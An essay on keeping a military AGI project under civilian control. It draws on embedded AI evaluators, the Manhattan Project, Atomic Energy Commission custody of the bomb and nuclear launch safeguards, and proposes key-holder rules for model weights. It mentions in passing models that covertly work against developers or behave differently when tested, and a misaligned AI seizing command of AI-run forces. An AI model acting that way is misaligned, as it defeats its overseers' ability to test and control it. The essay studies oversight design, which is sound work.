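Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator showed how hard independence is to arrange. It named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, and will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October Anthropic also gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, desks, equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes'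 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
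- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models while they are still in training.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under those limits, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security or intellectual property, though it agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavorable (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the evaluators OpenAI chose but concludes that the terms fall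 short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

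These agreements are between companies and private organizations, and none gives a government body a similar place inside a laboratory. The closest American precedent is the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, notes that these agreements were also voluntary and that the institute had to compete for staff against salaries near $1 million. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025. Testing a model that a company hands over would also reveal much less than working beside the people who train it.

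A military project could copy the arrangement by giving a team of outside evaluators security clearances and placing them in the laboratory. They would understand the work and see it every day. But the Pentagon would control their clearances, as OpenAI controls Apollo's access, and secrecy rules would stop them from publishing, which is their main source of leverage. Congress would have to give them a legal right to report directly to its committees instead, and pay them itself.

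### How governments choose a form of control

Tighter control over experts can make them less useful. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a state relying on private experts cannot maximize both competence and control. In their theory, rapid technological change pushes the state to leave the experts alone, while rivalry with another power pushes it to take charge.

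Their evidence is a single case, American policy on autonomous weapons from the 1990s to the early 2020s. They use process tracing, which means following decisions in order and checking official documents for the reasons behind them. They judge technological change by patents, computing power and reported breakthroughs, and rivalry partly by military spending. The United States outspent China about thirteen times over in the 1990s, but only 3.7 times by 2015. They find four periods:

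| Period | Technological change | Rivalry | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies pool their resources |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Voluntary guidelines for companies |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own capacity |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

Each arrangement disappointed officials and led to another reform. Party politics explains this pattern less well, because the George W. Bush administration's light approach continued in Obama's first term, and the effort to build capacity inside the state peaked under Trump.

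Johansen and Kruck acknowledge that a study of one country and one kind of weapon can't establish a general theory. Their ratings are also debatable. They call technological change moderate in the late 2010s, largely because patenting leveled off, but researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The events of 2026 only partly fit their theory. Both pressures were strong, so it predicts binding rules. The Pentagon did use coercion against Anthropic, but the White House accord is voluntary.

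With a military AGI laboratory, the state would again be building its own capacity, as it tried to do in the late 2010s, but with technology that changes much faster than it did then. The earlier attempt struggled because the Pentagon lacked expertise and companies were better at attracting talent. An AGI project that put its researchers under close military control could likewise lose many of the people it most needed.

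## Civilian scientists under military command, from Los Alamos to the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Army faced this risk in 1943, when it planned to commission the scientists designing the atomic bomb as officers. The Manhattan Project is the closest American precedent for an AGI project under a general. After the war, Congress gave the bombs to a civilian agency, but within about twenty years the military held all of them.

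### Groves, Oppenheimer and the University of California

Scientists outside the government proposed the project. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists tried to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, according to a Department of Energy history. The Army took over much of the work in 1942 at the request of Vannevar Bush, the civilian director of the government's wartime research office, who transferred engineering design, purchasing and site selection to the Army Corps of Engineers. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, gives two reasons for the transfer: secrecy seemed to call for an armed service, and the Corps knew how to build large plants.

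Brigadier General Leslie Groves took command that September. A letter of February 25, 1943, from Groves and James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy, sets out who was in charge of what (Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*). Groves had "over-all executive responsibility" for the project but worked under a Military Policy Committee, whose members were Bush as chairman, a general, and an admiral. Conant attended every meeting as Bush's alternate.

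The letter divided authority at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a civilian physicist, directed the research and was responsible for keeping the civilian staff and their families from revealing secrets. An Army officer who reported to Groves was in charge of the post's soldiers, housing and guards, though the guards enforced the secrecy precautions that Oppenheimer considered necessary. The scientists worked for the University of California under its contract with the War Department, so no officer was their direct superior.

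Groves also accepted some outside review. According to *Oversight committee formed as Lab begins research*, Conant persuaded him that a committee of scientists and engineers should review the laboratory's research program, and told him that researchers were used to such reviews. The committee reported to both men in May 1943 and endorsed much of the program. It resembled today's embedded evaluators, although its members only visited the laboratory.

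### The plan to put the scientists in uniform

Under the letter, the laboratory would be civilian at first. Its scientific and engineering staff would consist of commissioned officers starting no earlier than January 1, 1944. Groves and Conant justified the change by citing the danger of the later experiments and the need for special security. Civilians could decline a commission, but the letter did not offer them another way to stay.

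Oppenheimer accepted the plan, but the people he wanted to recruit did not. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts, thought a military environment was bad for research. *The Manhattan Project* reports a wider fear among scientists that a chain of command was ill suited to scientific decisions. Rank makes it harder for a junior physicist to point out a mistake in a senior colleague's calculation.

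The promise of a civilian first year was a compromise to win them over. According to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Bacher agreed to lead the experimental physics division but at the same time submitted a resignation that would take effect the moment the Army militarized the laboratory. Rabi served only as a consultant.

The Army never carried out the plan. If it had, Bacher would have resigned immediately and others probably would have followed, in the middle of a race the Army thought it might lose. The Army also needed commissions less than Groves had expected, because it could fence the site, censor the mail and investigate the staff while they remained civilians. But by 1945 the staff at Los Alamos also included well over a thousand soldiers with technical training, who could not resign.

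Bacher had influence because he was hard to replace and stated his terms before he joined. AI researchers recruited by a military project could also state their terms before joining, and writing a resignation letter in advance would have very little downside for them. They would have less leverage once they had moved to a secure site and no competing laboratory remained.

### What compartmentalization cost

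Groves used compartmentalization to limit what a spy could learn, and it also suited his demand that scientists stick to the immediate problem rather than pursue interesting side questions.

Compartmentalization caused a serious hazard at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Richard Feynman, a Los Alamos physicist, later recalled that a visiting colleague found workers there handling uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army had withheld this because it would reveal what the uranium was for. Oppenheimer insisted that the plant's staff learn enough to work safely, and Feynman went to explain. Szilard claimed after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by more than a year, but he was a bitter critic of Groves, and nobody can check the estimate.

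Oppenheimer relaxed the rule inside Los Alamos. He held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff discussed the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. Building the bomb required nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives, so a specialist in one field often needed to know what had gone wrong in another. In the summer of 1944, the staff learned that plutonium from reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganized much of the laboratory around another design, implosion. He probably could not have done this so quickly if most of his scientists had first needed to learn what the problem was.

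Secrecy also left the Army Air Forces unprepared to use the bomb. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* quotes an account of the service in 1945–46, when it had only a few suitable aircraft, six people able to arm the bomb, and no realistic plans for using it.

An AGI laboratory would have the same reasons to share information among its staff. One team might know that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, while another relies on those tests to approve the model for use. If secrecy rules kept the teams apart, neither would see the danger, just as the Oak Ridge workers could not. A policy like Oppenheimer's, which let staff talk openly with each other but kept strict secrecy toward outsiders, would reduce this risk. But it would also let a spy or disloyal employee steal more.

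### The scientists' advice on using the bomb

Compartmentalization also kept scientists out of political decisions. On May 5, 1943, the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb and leaned toward a Japanese target, according to Arjun Makhijani's *Always the Target* (IEER). David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the laboratory's historian, told Makhijani that the scientists had no idea of this. Many of them had joined to build a bomb before Germany did, and they believed Germany was the target until its defeat was near.

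The formal discussion came two years later. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee with President Truman's approval, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) recounts. Its members, all civilians, included Bush, Conant, the under secretary of the navy and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. A Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee. On June 1 the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning.

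Scientists in Chicago tried to change this. A group at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on June 11. It warned that a surprise attack would damage trust in the United States and start an arms race, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck and Compton took it to Washington the next day. They could not see Stimson, so they left it at his office. Compton added a note saying the report had not considered how many lives the bomb might save.

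On June 16, the Scientific Panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists disagreed, then concluded, "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The panel also claimed no special competence in political and military questions, which is close to how Huntington wanted officers to think of themselves. The Interim Committee upheld its own recommendation on June 21.

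The panel had also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. The committee took less of this advice, recommending only that Truman mention a new kind of weapon at the coming Potsdam summit, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. The version of July 17, with 70 signatures, asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to the Army on July 24. Groves received it the next day and kept it until August 1, when he sent it to Stimson's office. Truman apparently never saw it. The order to attack had gone out on July 25, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. When Szilard wanted to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it.

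Groves clearly obstructed the petition, but he probably didn't change the outcome. The civilian leaders had decided weeks earlier to use the bomb, and they had heard the case for a demonstration. They could also overrule Groves. He led the selection of targets and favored Kyoto, but Stimson removed the city from the list because of its cultural importance.

The scientists also disagreed among themselves about whether and how to use the bomb. In a July poll of 150 of them in Chicago, 15 percent chose whatever military use would be most effective, while 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Most of the others favored a demonstration without an attack, and only 2 percent wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war.

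Military command therefore silenced some scientists, but civilian leaders made the decision. The choice of advisers mattered as much as the delay. Dissenters' views reached Stimson mainly through Compton and Oppenheimer, who ran large parts of the project and disagreed with those views. A national AGI project would have the same problem if its leader heard from staff only through the laboratory directors, even if that leader were a civilian.

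### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The next dispute was over who would control atomic energy in peacetime. War Department lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress in October 1945. It proposed a full-time administrator supervised by a part-time board, and active officers could have filled any of these posts. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first, but many younger scientists campaigned against it because they feared that the project's wartime secrecy would become permanent.

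Senator Brien McMahon offered an alternative bill, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Under it, five full-time members and a general manager, all civilians, ran the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The commission would develop, manufacture and keep custody of atomic weapons. It took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

The military kept a role in this civilian system. An officer had to head the AEC's division of military application. Senator Arthur Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on all military uses of atomic energy. Vandenberg did not want the commission to have "a single closed door" to that committee or to the congressional joint committee that oversaw the commission. If the liaison committee objected to a decision, the service secretaries could appeal to the president.

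The Act also let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time" in the interest of national defense. The military later obtained the stockpile through this clause, without any change to the principle of civilian custody.

### How the military obtained the bombs

The armed services asked for custody of the bombs before the AEC had opened. According to a 1948 memorandum, they argued that a commander cannot rely on a weapon that someone else keeps. They also said that troops needed to know how the bomb looked, how to handle it and what condition it was in, and that control should not be divided in a crisis. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, replied that the bomb was not just another weapon, because any use of it would have enormous political consequences. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, added that the bombs were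 too complicated for soldiers to maintain.

Truman sided with Lilienthal in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. But the AEC lacked the staff to look after the weapons. By 1950 one permanent storage site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the bombs under the commission's supervision. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978) describes this arrangement and traces the transfers that followed.

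| Date | Decision | US stockpile that year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman leaves all weapons with the AEC | 56 |
| 1950–1951 | Truman sends bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, then transfers a few cores for Guam | 438 (1951) |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower lets the military have cores to match bombs on carriers and at certain bases | 1,161 |
| August 1955 | The AEC keeps custody of dispersed weapons above 600 kilotons | 2,280 |
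| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers all dispersed weapons, leaving the military with about 82 percent of the stockpile | 12,305 |
| February 1967 | Johnson transfers the remaining finished weapons | 31,255 |

The last figure was the stockpile's historic peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

The AEC learned about some of these decisions late. In April 1951 its chairman, Gordon Dean, called the White House after finding out that the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear cores. By the time he got there, Truman had already decided to approve the request.

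Civilian custody could also be a legal formality. After 1955 the AEC had to keep custodians wherever the military stored the largest weapons, including on ships at sea. Stationing civilians there proved impractical, so in 1956 the commission designated the commanding officers of the ships and bomber bases as its custodians.

By the 1960s the AEC no longer resisted military control. According to a paper that Belk sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*), any concerted effort for civilian control had ended by the spring of 1956. The commission itself proposed the final transfer, which would eliminate 36 positions and save $293,000 a year.

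Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, describes the transfer of the bombs from civilian to military custody as a series of many small steps rather than a single decision. He identifies three causes that reinforced one another. The Soviet threat made speed more important. Later commissioners fought less hard for civilian custody than Lilienthal had. Weapons also changed, from bombs with a removable core, which a civilian could keep separately, to sealed designs that crews kept ready on missiles and aircraft. He does not treat the design change as inevitable, because designers could have kept the core separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

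Civilian ownership was therefore not enough to keep the bombs in civilian custody. The AEC legally owned them but depended on soldiers to do the work, and a president could override it without asking Congress. Once the military had learned to maintain the bombs, the AEC could also no longer use its technical competence to argue for keeping custody.

Losing custody of the weapons did not end civilian control. Civilian presidents made each of these transfers and kept the authority to order the weapons' use, apart from some powers that Eisenhower delegated to commanders in advance. *Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992) treats custody as one critical part of the nuclear command system. Electronic locks later gave civilians some control over weapons that soldiers held.

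For an AGI project, the equivalent danger is a law that gives a civilian department the model weights while military staff run the data center. A commander might obtain a copy for exercises, then one for emergencies, and finally one for daily use, and each request could be reasonable. Congress could slow this down by requiring its own approval for any transfer and by funding enough civilian staff to run the system without military help. It would also need a main reason for civilian custody other than technical difficulty, which would no longer apply once officers learned to run the model.

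### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer's case shows that a civilian agency can discipline experts too. After the war he chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which in October 1949 advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on the weapon anyway. In November 1953 William Borden accused Oppenheimer of spying, and the next month President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets.

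The AEC then sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's deputy and was now the commission's general manager, signed it. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, which the Army had largely known about when it cleared him in 1943. Another charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

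A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. His lawyer lacked a clearance and had to leave the room when the board discussed secret material. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On June 29 the commissioners voted four to one against restoring the clearance, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

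The commission had some legitimate grounds for its decision against Oppenheimer. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of Soviet contacts, and a majority of the commissioners cited his character and associations, not his opinions. But officials had known about the lie for years and had kept relying on his advice. The government reopened the matter only after he had lost an argument over policy and made powerful enemies, including the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

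In Feaver's terms, withdrawing a clearance is a large penalty that is easy to impose. Officials don't have to prove a crime, and the expert loses access to the documents needed for a defense. Other experts notice and keep some warnings to themselves, though nobody can count how many. In an AGI project, a safety researcher who objected to a training run could lose access in the same way. A fair system would give clearance decisions to officials with no stake in the disputed policy and provide accused staff with lawyers cleared to see the evidence.

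### Comparing Los Alamos with an AGI project

The Manhattan Project and a military AGI project differ first in who has the technical knowledge at the start. University scientists understood nuclear physics in 1942, but nobody had built a bomb. The Manhattan Project produced most of the missing knowledge itself, and the government controlled that knowledge from the beginning. With AGI, private companies already know how to train the most capable systems. A general who took over AGI development would depend on the companies' staff from the first day, even more than Groves depended on Bacher.

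AI researchers can also leave more easily than scientists at Los Alamos could. The government arranged draft deferments for the civilians there, and a young man who quit could expect to lose his. Few scientists left for reasons of conscience. The best known is Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. An AI researcher today faces no draft and can usually find well-paid work at another company. Leaving would become harder if the government merged the leading companies into one project, or if secrecy rules kept former staff out of the field.

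Private ownership would give companies much more influence than they had in 1945. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that executives from DuPont, Union Carbide and two other companies spoke to the Interim Committee. But their companies mostly built or ran plants that the government owned, so in 1946 Congress could make nuclear material public property without taking much from anyone. AI companies own their models' weights, and they own or lease their computers. A government that wanted these would have to contract for them, buy them or seize them, and a seizure would bring lawsuits and claims for compensation.

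Unlike the atomic bomb, AI models have millions of civilian customers, so classifying them as the 1946 Act classified bomb designs would shut down a large industry. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), a critique of nuclear analogies for AI, quotes experts who find no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public. But the market also helps overseers, because a senator today can ask independent experts what commercial models can do. Members of Congress in 1945 had never seen an atomic bomb until the Army used one. Commercial models become a less useful guide to a secret model if the secret model is far ahead.

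The AEC is a poor precedent for custody of an AGI model's weights. The AEC could count its bombs even when soldiers guarded them, but a count would not reveal that someone had copied a set of weights. The military also had to wait for the AEC to build each weapon, which gave the commission years in which to bargain, whereas one transfer of weights could supply thousands of users.

The analogy with Los Alamos also breaks down because AGI researchers could lose the bargaining power its scientists had. Groves made concessions to people like Bacher because he had no other way to get the work done. If an AGI project's own systems took over most of the research, as Aschenbrenner expects, its commander could ignore researchers' threats to resign. Researchers would have to secure civilian status, open discussion and a right to object while the project still needed them.

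## Access rules: the always/never dilemma

Once the American military had custody of every finished nuclear weapon, civilians had to rely on rules and devices to control who could fire one. A nuclear weapon must always work when a lawful authority orders its use, even after a surprise attack on the capital. It must also never work without such an order, whatever a thief, a careless crew or a disobedient commander does. Peter Feaver made this conflict, the always/never dilemma, a central problem of *Guarding the Guardians*.

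A measure that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet. A coded lock that stops a rebellious captain also stops a loyal captain who can't get the code, and handing out more copies makes the code easier for both to get. A few improvements avoid this conflict. For example, a radio link that survives an attack lets leaders keep tight control and still give orders.

Civilian control adds a third demand, that no general decides when to use the weapon, however reliable and secure the general keeps it.

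### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver distinguishes between assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, which favors "never", civilians can block a weapon's use, for example by withholding a code that commanders need. Under delegative control, which favors "always", commanders can fire the weapon alone, and civilians depend on the commanders' training and loyalty.

Most nuclear states fall somewhere between these extremes. An article in War on the Rocks describes states shifting between the two as they place more or less importance on being able to retaliate quickly. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* adds that some states may change their arrangements during a crisis, because their weapons must work in the worst case. Civilian control in those states would be weakest when leaders were most frightened, and an inspector who visited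 in peacetime would overestimate how strong it would be in a crisis.

In an AGI project, a commander who had the weights and the computers to run them would have delegative control, whatever the law required. Civilians would have assertive control if the computers could load the weights only with a code that civilians held. Some military writers already favor delegation. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon organize AI agents under commanders, run them on models that the units control, and learn to trust them by watching how they perform when cut off from headquarters. This would help units whose communications an enemy had jammed, but it would also give many units copies of the weights.

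### Locks, paired crews and codes

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The Kennedy administration began installing these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe. The earliest did little more than lock the firing system. Later versions encrypted information the weapon needs to detonate properly, and some could wreck the weapon if anyone tampered with it.

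The lock prevents a thief, an ally or an American officer who has the weapon from using it without an order. But the code may not arrive if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds it. The Navy resisted such locks on its missile submarines for decades because a submarine can lose contact with the shore. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, civilians believed for years that they had a form of control that the command had quietly removed, so whoever installs a lock also needs to check who sets the code.

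Such safeguards are also designed mainly for the period before a president gives an order. According to a War on the Rocks article on limited nuclear strikes, the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after the first limited strike, when leaders most need to control escalation.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. A Minuteman crew has two officers, who must turn their keys together at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. The missiles launch immediately only if a crew in another underground center does the same. If only one crew turns its keys, a timer starts, and the other centers can cancel the launch before the timer runs out. This addresses both sides of the dilemma by letting a single surviving crew carry out a lawful order while giving other crews time to stop an unauthorized launch.

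A two-person rule protects against one deranged, bribed or careless person. It also lets one person obstruct a lawful order, and it fails if both people conspire or if each stops checking because the other seems reliable.

Authentication codes guard against orders from impostors. The president carries a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", whose codes prove his identity to the military. The command center then sends the crews a coded message, which they compare with codes in a safe. People check these codes, whereas the code for a permissive action link unlocks a device. If a crew could launch without an enabling code, only its willingness to follow the procedure would prevent an unauthorized launch.

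Someone who stole the president's authentication card could make a false order look genuine, and losing the card could delay a real order. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote in his memoir that the White House once lost track of the codes for months. Authentication also confirms only who gave an order, so it would not stop a reckless order from the real president.

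Predelegation is a leader's advance permission for commanders to use weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower gave it to several commanders because they might not have time to contact Washington during a Soviet attack. An enemy then gains less by killing the president, but a commander could misread the situation and start a nuclear war. This risk worried the Kennedy administration, especially after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and was one reason for the locks. A government can grant the authority to use weapons separately from the ability, because a commander with predelegated authority still can't use locked weapons without the codes.

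### The president's sole authority

Only the president, or a lawful successor, can decide to use U.S. nuclear weapons, and the president does not need anyone's agreement. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, describes this authority as a hallmark of American policy since the early Cold War, but notes that succession and predelegation can transfer or extend it.

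Sole presidential authority keeps generals from starting a nuclear war on their own judgment, and it saves time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) explains that a president who wanted to launch before enemy missiles landed might have only minutes, while in other situations leaders could have days or weeks.

The new danger is the president. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (Rudesill, 2021) lists three "nuclear nightmares": an attack that is imminent or under way, a rogue president and a hasty one. The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike helps the country respond to an attack, but it makes the other two nightmares worse. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from President Nixon, although Nixon did not need his consent.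 If Nixon had given such an order, officers would have had to choose which of two civilian leaders to obey.

CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* says some might call this arrangement "maximum civilian control over maximum military lethality", but calls it precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise. A president with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from options that officers wrote long before.

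Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to approve a first nuclear strike. Gibbons reports that most Americans in polls are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* opposes the change even when the president's stability is uncertain. Its argument relies on the "always" side of the dilemma, because each additional approval required is another point where a valid order could fail.

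That argument is strong when missiles are already in the air but weaker for a first strike that leaders have discussed for a week. Wellerstein (2020) treats the concentration of authority at the top as a question of degree. Most large decisions in an AGI project would also leave time for deliberation. Starting a three-month training run or deploying a new model can usually wait a day for a second signature, though defending a power grid against a cyberattack might not be able to wait a minute.

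### Four acts that need separate rules

Nuclear rules mostly govern one event, the weapon's use. An AGI model gives its holders at least four different powers, and a person could misuse any one of them separately. The rules in this table are suggestions adapted from nuclear controls. No government is known to have adopted them as a set.

| Act | Possible rule | If the rule is too loose | If it is too strict |
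|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Several key-holders from different offices must approve each copy | A copy leaves the project, and later rules no longer apply to it | One fire or attack destroys the only copy |
| Running the model | Key-holders approve users, tasks and computing power for a fixed period | A commander uses the model in secret | The model stops in an emergency because an approval has expired |
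| Changing its instructions or training | The computers run only a version that independent testers have approved | Someone makes the model loyal to one person | A known defect stays in service |
| Connecting it to weapons or networks | Key-holders approve each connection separately | An error or false order spreads to other systems | The model can't respond to a fast attack |

Copying the weights should have the strictest rule because it is seldom urgent. The project could make a few backup copies at the start, store them in separate vaults, and then refuse nearly every later request for a copy. A combatant command that wanted the model for an exercise could use it over a secure connection instead of receiving the weights.

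Changes to training or instructions are the hardest to see from outside. An officer with access to the model's standing instructions could add a line telling it to treat messages from his office as orders from the president. Authentication codes would not help, because the model would accept the officer's orders as genuine. To catch this, the computers could check a digital signature each time they loaded the model, as a phone does before installing an update. This check would delay repairs, so the project would need a quick way to return to the last approved version.

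The United States already has some rules about connecting AI to weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that this agreement was easy to reach because neither man would have considered anything else. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 also covers AI in nuclear command. For other weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

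However, a model can influence the use of force without being connected to a trigger. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritize targets during the Iran war. The article argues that militaries designed their oversight for decisions made at human speed, while AI now produces judgments faster than anyone can question them. A rule about connections should therefore also cover systems that only give advice, at least when people act on that advice within minutes.

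### Five key-holders

Suppose five officials each hold a key to the model. When a lawful order arrives, each official is available to turn the key with probability 0.9. In a given year, each is willing to misuse access with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the five are independent, so one person's absence or disloyalty doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

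If any one key is enough, a lawful order fails only when all five officials are absent. The chance of that is 0.1⁵, so availability is 99.999 percent. But one dishonest official is also enough for misuse, so the probability of misuse is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. If all five keys are needed, availability falls to 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and misuse requires five dishonest officials.

For a rule that requires *k* keys, both columns come from the same formula. The chance that at least *k* of five people are available (or dishonest), when each is so with probability *p*, is the sum of

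C(5, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ⁱ

for every *i* from *k* to 5. C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from five.

| Keys required | A lawful order succeeds | Enough key-holders are willing to misuse access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of the five keys looks like the best choice. Compared with requiring one, it reduces misuse by a factor of almost 200 and lowers availability by less than one percentage point. Requiring all five would lower availability by another 40 points to remove a risk that is already small.

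The result depends heavily on the officials acting independently. Suppose one president appointed three of the five officials, and the three always act together. If there is a 5 percent chance that this group is willing to misuse access, the risk under the three-key rule is 5 percent instead of 0.12 percent, because the group holds enough keys to act alone. Requiring a fourth key reduces the risk to about 0.5 percent, because the group then needs at least one of the two outsiders. If all five share the same loyalty, the risk is 5 percent under every rule in the table. Collusion has a similar effect, since one dishonest official can get three keys by persuading or threatening two colleagues.

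Availability has the same weakness. If there is a 2 percent chance that one attack cuts off all five officials, no rule can give more than 98 percent availability.

Choosing key-holders from different institutions would therefore do more good than adding keys. Congress probably couldn't appoint any of them itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't appoint officials who exercise significant executive authority. If the president appoints all the key-holders and can dismiss them freely, the president could replace any who refuse an order. Fixed terms would make this harder if the courts allowed them.

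Independent key-holders also create a problem for civilian control. Three officials who disagreed with a lawful order could block it by doing nothing. If some of them were officers, the military would gain part of a veto over the president. Kohn's standard would require all the key-holders to be civilians, or at least enough of them to turn the keys without an officer.

A shutdown switch needs its own calculation. Letting any one of the five officials stop the model would be the best rule if the model were dangerous, but it also gives a 22.6 percent chance that at least one of them is willing to stop it for a bad reason, perhaps during a war. Something like the Minuteman timer might work. One official could pause the model for an hour, and a longer shutdown would require three.

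### Torges's three safeguards

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Stefan Torges (2026) of the research organization Forethought proposes adapting nuclear safeguards to AI-run forces. His argument starts from the limited independence of human soldiers, who can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A corrupt or mistaken commander therefore does not automatically control everyone below. AI systems that obeyed perfectly would pass a bad order along without resistance. A foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup or a misaligned AI system could then control the force by controlling the few remaining points of command.

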